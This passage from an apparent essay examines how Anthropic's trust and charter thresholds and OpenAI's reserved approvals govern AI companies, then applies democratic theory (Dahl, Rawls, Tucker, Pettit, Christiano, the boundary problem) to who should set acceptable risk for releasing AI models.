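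According to the Chinese report, however, the committee can only respond to the Trust's actions. The founders can use this procedure to resist a new appointment or to protect a director whom the trustees want to dismiss, but they cannot use it to remove the designated director if that person already agrees with the trustees. The employees' vote therefore checks changes to the board but gives neither the founders nor the employees a general power to overrule the Trust.

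The Trust can also weaken its own position by leaving a seat empty. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. The Trust had then chosen only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the charter in force earlier in October let the chief executive break a tied board vote. If the six had split evenly over whether to hold back a model, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have decided, despite the Trust's right to elect a majority. The charter that replaced it at the public offering may or may not have kept this rule.

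Once the founders leave and their Class F share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will make it harder for ordinary shareholders to replace the board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic then, but thinks it is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. The trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They might be very good at judging a merger or a chief executive but still need outside help to evaluate an AI model.

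### What would it take to change the Trust?

The Trust's right to elect directors protects the company's mission only if shareholders cannot easily take that right away. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created Class T stock when it closed its Series C funding round, and that the number of directors the Trust could elect rose in stages. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. On this view, the trustees might be independent only until they did something investors disliked.

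A later version of the charter, the certificate of incorporation, partly addressed the objection. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 analysis on the site AI Lab Watch, changing the terms of Class T required the agreement of at least 75% of the board and a special shareholder majority called the Transfer Approval Threshold. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, records two ways of reaching that threshold from November 2025: agreement by the holders of at least 75% of the founders' voting stock, or by the holders of 85% of the voting power.

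These figures are enough to work out who could have blocked a change. Suppose the board had five seats, three of them filled by the Trust, as that certificate envisaged, and the founders and investors wanted to end the Trust's power to elect directors:

- **On the board**, 75% of five is 3.75, so four directors had to agree, and any two could block. The Trust's three directors could stop the change with one vote to spare, even if every shareholder supported it.
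- **Among the founders**, suppose all seven held equal amounts of voting stock, as they roughly did in 2026. Five of them would hold only 71% of it, so six had to agree, and two could close this route.
- **Among all voters**, holders of slightly more than 15% of the voting power could close the 85% route.

If two of the Trust's directors had changed sides and the board had approved the proposal, shareholders who opposed it would have needed to block both routes, because either was sufficient. Two founders could have done this with enough investors to bring the opposition above 15%. But the Trust's directors were the stronger obstacle, particularly because the trustees could replace a director who seemed likely to change sides.

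The example covers only changes to the charter. A separate contract, the trust agreement, governs the trustees, and Morley and colleagues described supermajorities of shareholders that could change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the AI Lab Watch analysis, describes the charter's protections as looking like a genuine attempt to make the Trust independent. A note before its list of clauses warns that most of the shareholders' power over the Trust probably lies in the unpublished agreement, especially in their right to "enforce" it. A lawsuit to enforce the agreement could put pressure on trustees even if the charter left their powers unchanged.

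Another provision in earlier certificates protected investors. According to loops, certain matters required the approval of either 61% of the directors or one director elected by the preferred shareholders, apparently Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. On a board of seven, five directors would have had to agree if Razavi did not. The Trust's four directors, normally a majority, therefore could not have approved a listed matter by themselves, and Razavi could not have blocked one that five other directors supported. The matters were listed in a confidential agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned models. The certificate of September 2026 no longer contained the clause.

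That September certificate also gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. The Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes consented. Because the Trust is the only holder of Class T, Delaware's rule on class votes would also let it block a change that stripped Class T of its directors, even if the founders and all the Class A shareholders voted for the change.

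None of this shows what majority could change or end the Trust now. Anthropic replaced the September certificate when it went public, and the new prospectus's cover doesn't state the majority required. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. The old figures of 75% and 85% show how Anthropic once protected the Trust, but they may no longer apply.

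### Control and purpose, but rarely models

Almost everything these documents reserve concerns the company's purpose or who controls it. OpenAI's list protects the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, the wording of the mission and the ownership of the business. Anthropic's share classes determine who elects directors and who wins general shareholder votes. The supermajority requirements that outsiders can examine, which are in Anthropic's earlier certificates, protected the Trust's shares. None applied to decisions to train or release a model.

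OpenAI's six approvals do not mention starting a training run, using a model internally, releasing it or halting it. The Safety and Security Committee's right to intervene in safety matters comes from a separate contract. The approval for sales of material assets might cover the sale of a valuable model's parameters, depending on how the full agreements define "material". But OpenAI could apparently publish the same parameters for free without that approval, because an open-weight release is not a sale.

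The list also omits the rules for judging models. The nonprofit must approve changes to the Corporate Governance Guidelines, which govern how the board conducts its business. The memorandum does not give it the same right over the capability thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, which determine how dangerous a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards. The committee's contract may cover changes to those thresholds as "actions relating to safety and security", but the memorandum leaves this unclear. If the contract does not cover them, OpenAI's managers do not need the nonprofit's approval to change the thresholds.

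Anthropic's September certificate came closer to reserving a decision about a model. It required advance notice to the Trust of certain actions, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The notice was probably meant to give the trustees time to stop the transfer through their directors. As with California's 21 days, the trustees had no right to refuse the transfer themselves. It is also unclear whether "transfer" would include publishing a model's parameters, since no particular buyer or partner receives them.

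These terms partly reflect who negotiated them and why. California's Attorney General was protecting charitable assets, and so had reason to concentrate on the nonprofit's ownership, mission and presence in the state. Investors bargaining with Anthropic had similar reasons to care about new shares and control. Nobody in either negotiation specifically represented the people a dangerous release might harm, though the Attorney General and the trustees are supposed to serve the public in general.

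There is also a practical argument for not reserving decisions about models. Companies seldom change their mission or sell themselves, while a developer may release several models a year and make training decisions every day. If each of these needed written approval, the approving body would soon either delay the work or stop reading the proposals carefully. On this argument, it is better to reserve the choice of directors and let the directors supervise everything else.

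The argument is persuasive for routine decisions but weaker for rare ones. A developer rarely publishes the parameters of its most capable model or crosses its highest danger threshold for the first time, so requiring consent for those steps need not slow the rest of its work. Protecting the mission in the charter is a poor substitute for requiring consent, because a mission to benefit humanity does not settle whether a particular release is wise. Supporters of an open-weight release can cite that mission by pointing to the researchers and small companies that would use the model, and opponents can cite it by pointing to the attackers who would use it too.

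A charter can also include provisions that depend on a model's capabilities. Anthropic's notice requirement already depended on a judgement of this kind, though lawyers might worry that a phrase such as "sufficiently capable" is too vague or will quickly become outdated. The company could use the same trigger to require the trustees' approval, if it were willing to let them refuse.

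## Which decisions does democratic theory say may not be left to delegates?

Large democracies leave most decisions to delegates such as ministers, judges and central bankers. Political theorists generally hold that citizens, or the legislature they elect, may delegate technical work but should decide for themselves what the work is for, including how much risk to accept. The charters of OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line differently, mostly reserving questions of control and purpose. Theorists disagree about what to do when the public or its politicians are likely to choose badly.

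These authors write about states, so I start with a public example rather than a company. Suppose a coastal town can build a flood barrier either four or five metres high. The sea would overtop the lower barrier about once in 100 years and the higher one about once in 1,000 years, but the higher one costs twice as much. Families on low ground would benefit most, while everyone would pay. Somebody has to decide how much flooding to tolerate, and somebody has to judge whether the engineers' design meets that standard.

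### Choice, competence and time

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), proposed three criteria for deciding whether to accept a way of making decisions:

- **Personal choice.** People have reason to accept a procedure if its decisions match what they want. Since people want different things, this criterion usually favours majority voting among equals. Those who expect to lose may ask for guarantees that put some matters beyond the majority's reach.
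- **Competence.** People have reason to accept the authority of someone who knows more than they do. A ship's passengers would not want a vote on how to steer through fog.
- **Economy.** Taking part in decisions uses up time that people could spend on something else. If 1,000 residents each spoke for five minutes about the flood barrier, the meeting would last more than 83 hours.

For many decisions, the criteria lead to the same answer. Engineers can choose the type of concrete because residents have no strong wishes about it, engineers know more, and a vote would waste residents' time. The criteria conflict when a technical decision has serious consequences and people disagree about those consequences. If residents want the lower barrier because they underestimate the danger from the sea, the criterion of personal choice supports giving them a vote, while competence is a reason not to.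 Dahl offered no formula for such cases, so people have to weigh the criteria themselves.

Competence is also hard to use as a standard when people disagree about who is competent. *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano, 2015) raises this problem with proposals to give wiser citizens extra votes. Any standard of wisdom would be partisan, and citizens with fewer votes would have good reason to think their interests counted for less. The problem is smaller for narrow skills, because a town can agree more easily on who is a qualified engineer than on who is a good judge of what safety is worth.

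Christiano also gives a democratic reason for delegating, which is that even the least powerful citizens may have more control over their society under representative government than under direct democracy. Direct democracy seems to share power more equally, but without any division of labour it makes decisions so badly that everybody ends up with little control. This reason holds only as long as citizens can still direct what the delegates do.

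### Reasons that every citizen could accept

John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens should settle two kinds of question with reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. A religious doctrine, for example, would not be enough by itself. The first kind is constitutional essentials, which are the structure of government and the basic rights that majorities must respect, such as the right to vote and freedom of conscience. The second is matters of basic justice, which include equality of opportunity and the fair limits of economic inequality. Rawls set this standard because political power is coercive and most people cannot easily leave the society that exercises it over them.

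Rawls did not insist on this requirement for ordinary policy, such as most tax law, pollution control or money for museums. He wanted to establish it first where the case was strongest, and thought it usually desirable elsewhere but not always necessary. Ordinary policy also has lower stakes, because citizens who lose a vote on a museum can campaign again next year, which they could not do if they had lost the right to vote. The flood barrier would normally count as ordinary policy, but not if the town refused to protect one neighbourhood because of its residents' religion.

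Rawls's test concerns the reasons for a decision more than who makes it. He treated the United States Supreme Court, whose judges are unelected, as a model of the reasoning he had in mind. On his view, then, delegates can sometimes decide a fundamental question, provided they justify their decision with reasons every citizen could accept.

Christiano doubts that the requirement is fair even for fundamental questions. Rawls worried that living under principles one rejects is oppressive, but living in a society that ignores the principles one accepts may be just as oppressive. If research on stem cells from human embryos goes ahead, for example, people who think embryos are persons must live with what they regard as killing, while if the state bans it, people who reject that belief must watch patients suffer for lack of a treatment. Leaving the disputed belief out of the debate does not remove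 the burden on those who hold it. Christiano would let citizens argue from whatever reasons they think correct and then vote as equals, but a majority would lose its authority if it took away equal political rights, basic liberties or a minimum standard of living.

### Why expertise is not enough

Dahl counted competence as a reason to accept someone's authority. Tucker (2018) argues in *Unelected Power* that competence justifies only asking for advice. If politicians lacked only knowledge, an expert body could publish its advice and leave the decision to them. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes mainly about independent agencies such as central banks. Their officials control their own policy tools, have secure jobs and do not need yearly approval of their budgets, so neither voters nor politicians can easily steer them.

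Tucker thinks the better reason for independence is that some policies work only if people believe the government will stick to them. A government may sincerely promise low inflation and then want to cut interest rates before an election. People expect this, so they doubt the promise. Officials whose reputation depends on keeping inflation low are easier to believe. But Tucker concedes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that every part of government has trouble keeping its promises. This reason alone would therefore justify handing almost everything to independent experts.

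Tucker therefore sets further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. A legislature should give a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate and only if:

1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. the government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy;
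4. there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power materially;
6. the legislature can oversee the agency's work and, separately, whether the whole arrangement is working;
7. society can reward officials with enough esteem to keep them to the goal.

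The town in the example could reasonably give an independent authority the job of keeping the yearly chance of a flood below 1 in 1,000. The goal is clear, engineers elsewhere could check the work, and a future council might otherwise save money by neglecting maintenance. But the authority should not choose which neighbourhoods to leave unprotected.

Many laws do not meet Tucker's standard for a clear goal. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, must protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide how safe is safe enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission must trade off protecting investors, keeping markets fair and helping companies raise money, so a new chair can change policy by emphasising one of these goals. Tucker also criticises bank supervision as a "trust us" regime. Supervisors insist that they cannot publish the condition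 of individual banks, so legislators cannot judge the supervision until a bank has failed.

Tucker wants politicians to decide, or at least approve, how severe a shock the financial system as a whole should be able to withstand. The agency would then pursue that target. According to Money and Banking, the target could be stated as a limit on how often to expect a major crisis over a given period. Setting that limit is a political choice, even though meeting it takes expertise.

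### When politicians should let go

*Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) applies to elected politicians the legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. Politicians who draw electoral boundaries have an interest in the result, so many countries give the task to a commission. Pettit would add a commission to review large public spending in closely contested constituencies, where a government has a strong reason to buy votes.

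Voters' reactions can also distort a decision. Suppose a country often sentences offenders to community service instead of prison, and this works well overall. Sooner or later, somebody who avoided prison will commit a terrible crime, and a politician can win votes by demanding harsher sentences for everyone. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, faced a similar attack in the 1988 presidential election. His state's crime figures compared favourably with those elsewhere, but his opponent drew attention to a crime by a prisoner on temporary release. Pettit proposes a sentencing commission that represents experts, different opinions and the public, and considers total costs and benefits.

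Pettit suggests similar bodies for prostitution and drugs, because a public vote on these may reflect people's moral ideals instead of their views on which law would work best. When the question is where to put roads and prisons, he worries that the few people who would lose a lot organise better than the many who would gain a little. In these cases, he favours asking a random sample of perhaps 300 people for their opinions after they have studied and discussed the question.

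Pettit thinks democracy should make governments act on considerations that citizens in general recognise as relevant. On this view, taking these decisions away from elected politicians need not weaken democracy, as it would if democracy meant that the people's collective will should prevail. Elections help to find policies based on such considerations, but they do not stop a majority or a well-connected elite from passing measures that serve only itself. Citizens therefore also need ways to challenge decisions. Pettit compares them to newspaper editors, who can reject or change articles that others write. Editors influence even the articles they leave alone, because writers anticipate their objections. For this to work, citizens must be able to take a challenge to a court, tribunal or ombudsman separate from the body that made the decision.

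Pettit and Tucker disagree about who should decide drug policy. Tucker treats citizens' deep disagreement over the values involved as a reason to keep the decision with elected politicians, while Pettit treats it as a reason to keep politicians at a distance. Tucker's principles also forbid independent agencies to frame criminal laws. Pettit's proposal narrows the conflict by leaving parliament with ultimate control over the commissions, since a body that parliament can readily overrule is not fully independent in Tucker's sense. But an angry public could then push parliament into overruling a commission when Pettit most wants calm judgement.

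### Choosing ends and choosing means

In a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), Christiano offers another way to divide the work of government, in which citizens choose society's aims and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Judging a policy takes knowledge of science and law, skill at compromise and familiarity with the lives of the people it affects, and no single citizen could have all of this. Choosing aims mainly requires understanding people's interests, which an engineer does not necessarily understand better than anyone else. If the specialists faithfully pursue the aims citizens choose, citizens still direct their society without deciding most of the details.

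The usual objection is that nobody can separate ends from means so neatly. Residents cannot sensibly say how much flooding they will tolerate until engineers tell them what each level of safety would cost. They also care about the means themselves, and might find a barrier unacceptable if it met the safety target but destroyed the beach. Dahl similarly argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that nuclear strategy involves moral as well as technical judgements, and that military experts have no special competence in the moral ones.

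Values can even enter the scientific work. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can never completely prove a hypothesis, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, an engineer who declares a barrier safe on little evidence is taking a risk on the residents' behalf.

Christiano answers by defining aims broadly, an approach he began to develop in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Aims include the trade-offs citizens want between goals and any limits on acceptable means. For example, citizens can ask for protection against a flood that comes once in 1,000 years, unless that protection would cost more than a certain amount or destroy the beach. They can also listen to experts before choosing their aims, and revise those aims as they learn.

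This preserves the distinction as a division of responsibility, although the two jobs no longer happen in a strict order. Experts must explain what each option would involve, and return to the public when they meet a trade-off the public has not considered. This can fail because experts may not notice they are making a value choice, or may prefer not to mention it. *Deliberative Systems* describes how citizens' organisations and journalists can correct experts who are too attached to one view of a disease or risk. Outsiders can do this only if they know what the experts assumed.

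### Is the model below the threshold?

Two decisions at an AI developer resemble the two in the flood example. Suppose a safety framework lets the company release a model only if it adds less than a stated amount to an untrained person's chance of making a biological weapon. Staff must judge whether a new model stays below that threshold. Somebody must also choose the threshold, and so decide how much danger other people should bear in return for the model's benefits.

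| Author | Who should judge whether the model is below the threshold? | Who should choose how much risk others bear? |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl | Experts, for reasons of competence and time | Probably a wide group, because people want different things |
| Rawls | Anyone competent, if the threshold itself is justified | Depends on the risk; if it threatens basic rights, whoever decides needs reasons that all could accept |
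| Tucker | An independent body, if outsiders can check its work | Elected politicians |
| Pettit | A body with no stake in the answer, open to challenge | Elected politicians, or a commission under their ultimate control |
| Christiano | Experts | Citizens |

The tests largely agree that the technical judgement can be left to experts. Few outsiders could interpret the evaluations, and a general vote would be slow and probably less accurate. But the best experts may not be the developer's own managers, who gain if the model is found safe enough and so are judges in their own cause. They also have the commitment problem that Tucker sees in politicians. A company may sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model, then be tempted to release it when it learns that a rival is about to release one. A panel of independent evaluators would have less reason to approve the release.

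Independent evaluations could still be inaccurate. Tucker would delegate only where there is good reason to expect the tools to work. This can be doubtful for new kinds of danger, as when OpenAI underestimated its research model. If the panel also kept its results secret, outsiders would have to trust it until something went wrong, as they do with bank supervisors.

Rudner's argument applies here as well. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that the model is above the threshold. Call this chance *p*, the harm from releasing a model above the threshold *H*, and the loss from holding back one below it *L*. Releasing the model is expected to do less damage than holding it back if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if *p* is less than *L*/(*L* + *H*). If a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong delay, the company should release the model whenever *p* is below 20%, so at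 10% it goes ahead. If a wrong release is 99 times as bad, *p* must be below 1%, so the company waits. Evaluators who agree on every fact about the model could therefore reach opposite decisions because they weigh the two errors differently.

A wider body could deal with this in advance by setting the standard of proof as well as the threshold, for example by requiring evaluators to be at least 99% confident before a release. Without such a rule, the experts are helping to choose the goal while appearing only to measure something. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves similar room for judgement when it asks for safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm, since that word, like an adequate margin of safety, does not specify how much risk is too much.

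### How much risk may a developer impose on others?

Suppose publishing a model's parameters would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or an average of 10 deaths a year, and that the model would also help doctors save 50 lives a year. Experts could supply these estimates, and on average the release would save lives. But the people killed in an attack might not be the people the doctors would have saved, and many people would want to give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe. The developer cannot decide how to weigh these harms and benefits from technical knowledge alone. None of the five authors gives experts special authority over that decision merely because they made the estimates.

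Rawls's test depends on how severe the risk is. He left ordinary pollution control outside the constitutional essentials, and a model that slightly increased online fraud would probably fall outside them too. But a model that might let a small group seize power or kill large numbers of people would threaten the basic rights his theory protects. The developer of such a model could not justify the risk by saying that humanity ought to give way to a superior form of intelligence, because others could reasonably reject that belief.

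But requiring reasons that everyone could accept would not necessarily favour caution. Patients who miss a treatment because the developer withheld the model also have to live with somebody else's view of acceptable risk. This is Christiano's objection to Rawls applied to model releases, and it holds for any rule that requires very wide consent to release a model but none to withhold it.

Tucker and Pettit would disagree most after an accident. The public might then demand a ban on a whole class of models, including harmless ones, much as a single crime can lead to harsher sentences for everyone. Pettit would want a commission to weigh all the advantages and disadvantages before politicians acted. Tucker would reply that preferences about AI are far from settled, so a legislature should not yet hand the question to an independent body. Tucker's position seems stronger when the decision is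 what limit to set, because a commission would have no agreed goal to pursue. Pettit's procedures could still improve that decision, for instance by giving legislators the considered views of a random sample of the public.

Pettit's idea of citizens as editors works well for a model that the developer can withdraw if a challenge succeeds, but a successful challenge to an open-weight release would come too late. Pettit recommends consulting people in advance to reduce the need for later challenges, but consultation would not let them refuse. When a decision is irreversible, people must be able to challenge and stop it before it takes effect.

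Applied strictly, these theories imply that a legislature, rather than a vote inside a company, should decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code sets a limit on that risk, so managers make a choice that most of these theorists would assign to citizens or their representatives.

A developer could object that it is not the public's delegate. Car makers decide how safe to make their cars without asking pedestrians to vote, and Rawls applied his test to a society's basic institutions, not to the internal affairs of every association. But car makers must also meet public safety standards, which pedestrians can try to change through elections. The comparison therefore supports a public limit on the risks from AI more than it supports letting developers choose their own.

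Until there is a public limit, wider agreement inside the company is only a partial substitute for one. Even a large majority of directors would have no better claim than the chief executive to decide what strangers should risk. A developer could come closer to Tucker's arrangement by asking a wider body to publicly approve a measurable limit, and leaving independent experts to apply it to each model. The developer would have to go back to that body to change the limit, or if a model posed a danger nobody had considered when setting it. Tucker similarly says central banks should seek to consult elected politicians before using lawful powers in ways legislators never imagined.

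## Whose consent counts: shareholders, employees, users or everyone affected?

Before a wider group can approve the release of a model, somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Suppose a Californian developer wants to publish the parameters of a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its shareholders and employees would gain if the release brought in customers. A small security company in Brazil would get a powerful tool for free. Patients at a Kenyan hospital that has never used the model could die if criminals used it to shut down the hospital's computers. By default, only the shareholders can vote at the company, and they do not vote on releases.

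A vote cannot settle who should take part in a decision, because somebody would first have to choose the voters. Philosophers call this the boundary problem, and they mostly argue about two answers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, a body owes a say only to the people its rules bind.

### Everyone with something at stake

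The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave the best-known argument for the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). States usually choose their electorates by territory or shared history. Goodin thought this makes sense only because people who live near one another usually affect one another's lives. If so, territory is just a rough guide to the links between people's interests, which are what matter. These links also reach further than the law does. A government's fishing quota binds only its own country's boats, but it affects everyone who fishes the same waters.

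It is harder to say who counts as affected, because that can depend on the result of the vote. The Kenyan patients may be harmed if the developer publishes its model, but will be unaffected if it keeps the model private. Limiting the vote to people the decision actually affects is therefore circular, since nobody could tell whether the patients were entitled to vote until the vote was over. The electorate must include everyone whom any possible outcome would affect.

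The choice of options matters too, since people who compare only a free release with a paid one have already ruled out waiting. An electorate that includes everyone who could be affected by any option that might have reached the agenda includes nearly everybody. Goodin concluded that the ideal would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, Goodin suggested that people might instead receive compensation under international law for decisions in which they had no part.

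Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argued that including too many people does no harm, because people with no stake in the result will vote at random and their votes should cancel out. They do cancel out on average, but in a huge electorate random votes can still decide a close vote. Suppose 10,000 affected people divide 52% to 48%, a margin of 400 votes, and a million unaffected people each toss a coin. The coin-tossers will reverse the result about one time in three.

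A narrower version might avoid this. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. Applied to a developer, this would exclude most of the world from a decision about a small translation model. It would still include the Kenyan patients, because attacks on hospitals are a foreseeable result of publishing a powerful hacking tool. So for the most dangerous models, even the narrower principle leads to a worldwide electorate.

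An electorate of everyone affected would contain people with very different amounts at stake. Their votes could be proportional to their stakes, but Goodin warned in the 2024 chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. Parliaments can reasonably give everyone an equal vote because they decide so many things that people's stakes roughly balance out. A water board has only one job, so the same people may have the most to lose every time, and an assembly that voted only on AI releases would have the same problem. Goodin prefers a higher tier of government with limited powers, which would deal with many kinds of cross-border effects and give everyone affected a vote.

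Some versions of the all-affected principle require less than a vote. Fung and Gray (2024) point out in *The All-Affected Principle* that people can also have influence by speaking at a hearing, by joining a union, or through a rule that makes decision-makers review the effects on them. Many of the theorists they discuss apply the principle to companies as well as governments. Some use it only as a warning sign. They think that if people stand to lose something important and have no influence, somebody should find out why.

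The political theorist David Miller doubts that having a stake in a decision gives anyone a right to take part in it. Candidates for a job may care about the result more than anybody, but they should not sit on the selection committee. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) argues that affected people can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes this requires consulting them, and more rarely giving them a place in the body that decides. A vote might not protect them anyway, because a majority with different interests can outvote them. The patients, for instance, would be far outnumbered by the people who wanted the free model.

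This objection is strong against a worldwide vote but weaker against giving affected people some other kind of power. Unlike a good selection committee, a developer's managers have a stake in the outcome of their decisions.

### People who must obey

The all-subjected principle starts from the fact that governments can force people to do things. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that people need the mental capacity to make plans, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will to run their own lives. Coercion always takes away some of that independence, even if it leaves plenty of options. Abizadeh concludes that a democratic state must let the people it coerces take part in making its rules. By this reasoning, foreigners should help decide border policy, since border guards use force against them as well as citizens.

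Abizadeh's principle is narrower than the all-affected principle but extends well beyond a country's citizens. Goodin has argued that the two are almost equally broad, because many states claim the right to prosecute terrorists or counterfeiters anywhere in the world. Miller replies that a law somebody will probably never encounter does not subject that person in the relevant sense. The test is whether a body's rules shape a person's life by protecting some options and closing off others.

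Under the all-subjected principle, the Kenyan patients get no vote on a model's release, although they may have the most to lose, because the release does not require them or anyone else to obey the developer. If criminals attack the hospital, the criminals, not the developer, impose their will on the patients. Users have some claim because a developer can change how its model behaves or close their accounts, but the claim is weak because they can usually switch to another model. It would be stronger if a school, an employer or a government office required them to use one particular model. Employees have the strongest claim because managers give them orders every working day.

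That seems the wrong answer to a question about danger to outsiders, but it need not mean that outsiders go unprotected. Miller distinguishes three things that can be wrong with a decision: who takes part in it, where it applies, and whether the body should be deciding that matter at all. Oxford's city council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and nobody thinks this makes it undemocratic. If a company's decision puts foreign hospitals at risk, one remedy is to let their patients vote, but another is to take the decision away from the company. (Limiting the release to one country would also work in principle, but not for parameters that anyone can copy.)

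*Defining the demos*, which criticises the all-affected principle, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that any group, like any individual, may run its own affairs but must not harm outsiders. A strict ban on putting outsiders at risk would be too broad for AI, since almost every useful technology imposes some risk on somebody. But a public limit on that risk would protect the patients without a global election.

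A limit needs an institution to set and enforce it, and at present that is usually a state. Song argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that states should remain the boundary of democracy, because both principles neglect the conditions democracy needs to work. But for a model used worldwide, this leaves the patients dependent on Californian or American voters, or on an agreement between governments.

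### Is a company like a state?

Employees' claim to a vote rests on a comparison between companies and states. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Robert Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in governing the state, it is also justified in governing companies, because both make decisions that bind their members. He held that members who are competent to judge those decisions have a right to take part in them, and that supplying money to a company does not by itself give investors a better right to rule it. González-Ricoy calls this the parallel-case argument and gives it a qualified defence in *Firms, States, and Democracy* (2014).

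In *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares the ordinary workplace to a government that gives almost everyone a superior whom they must obey. The superiors can change their orders without notice, and the people under them can neither vote them out nor insist on being consulted.

Critics reply that employees can leave, and that an employer can only threaten to dismiss people who disobey, while a state can imprison them. In 2016, the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras examined these and other objections to the comparison and rejected them all. Citizens keep their right to vote even though they are free to emigrate, and leaving a job can be expensive. Still, the comparison is less persuasive for well-paid AI researchers, whom rival companies are eager to hire, than for the workers Anderson has in mind. The researchers' departure also does not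 help the patients, because the company can still publish the model.

Another objection is that investors should have control because they risk their money. An investor who has bought new shares cannot demand the money back from the company, and might not have invested if employees could later vote to spend it on themselves. But employees also bear risks, and may find it harder to spread them, since most people have one job but can own shares in many companies. The argument from risk also supports giving a say to people outside the company, because limited liability can leave them bearing losses. If a company worth $100 billion causes $300 billion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $100 billion between them, and the victims bear the rest.

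Some critics also object that employees lack the expertise to run a company. González-Ricoy replies that voters could not run a ministry either, but they elect the people who do. The objection is particularly weak at an AI developer when the alternative is a shareholder vote, because many employees know far more about the models than investors do.

The most practical objection is that deciding together takes time and money. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, asks which groups can own a company without spending too much of both on disagreements. Investors with the same kind of share mostly want the same thing, which is for its value to rise. Employees may want different things, depending on their age, pay and work. If a company has to close one of two offices, the staff of each will vote to save their own, and the larger office can win even if it is the one losing money.

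Hansmann's main evidence is the pattern of ownership across industries. The 1990 article *When Does Worker Ownership Work* draws on law firms, whose partners own the firm and do similar work. The plywood co-operatives of the American north-west also fit the pattern, since their members did comparable jobs for equal pay. Employee ownership is rare in companies whose staff have less in common, and Hansmann (1998) concludes in *Employee Ownership Of Firms* that other forms of ownership typically have the advantage there. The pattern is suggestive but does not isolate the cause, because law firms also need little outside capital, which would make employee ownership easier even if the partners disagreed.

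A large AI developer looks more like the companies where employee ownership is rare. A safety researcher, a salesperson and an engineer about to sell valuable shares could each want something different from a release. Users and the general public have even less in common. But Hansmann's argument is about who should own a company and so control everything it does. Disagreement should do much less harm if a group votes on one or two questions a year, and some of that harm may be worth accepting when a mistake could kill people.

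Ferreras has proposed a company with two chambers, one for investors and one for employees, so that neither can govern without the other. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* warns that the two chambers could deadlock. Deadlock would delay a dangerous release, but it could also delay an emergency shutdown. The proposal also leaves out users and others affected by the company's decisions. Both chambers would represent people who profit from the company, and they might agree on a release whose risks fall on somebody else.

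### Who should govern AI?

People who want to "democratise" AI often mean that more people should be able to use it, which is different from giving them a say in what happens to it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings. Democratising use gives more people access to AI products, while democratising development lets more people build and alter models. Democratising profits spreads the money more widely. Democratising governance gives more people influence over decisions about use, development and profits.

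Making the use of AI more democratic can conflict with making its governance more democratic. A model that helps discover drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to design poisons. If the public wanted access restricted to a few laboratories, following its wishes would make governance more democratic but use less democratic. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence, because wide access is valuable only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. New Global Politics similarly points out that a company might share its profits widely without giving anyone else a fair and equal part in its decisions.

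Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, justified publishing the image generator Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was itself unelected, and although the release gave many people power over how they used the model, none of them had a say in whether the company should release it.

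Who, then, should make release decisions? Seger and colleagues consider several possibilities:

- **Existing democratic institutions** already have authority and procedures, but they can become stuck in political disputes and have authority only within their own borders.
- **Bodies of companies, researchers and campaigners** can bring together people from many countries. Some proposals would have small bodies of this kind review high-risk releases.
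- **Open public consultations** are easy to join, but the participants choose themselves and may not resemble the population.
- **Representative assemblies**, whose members a lottery selects to match the population, have a stronger claim to speak for it. They can question experts before making a recommendation.

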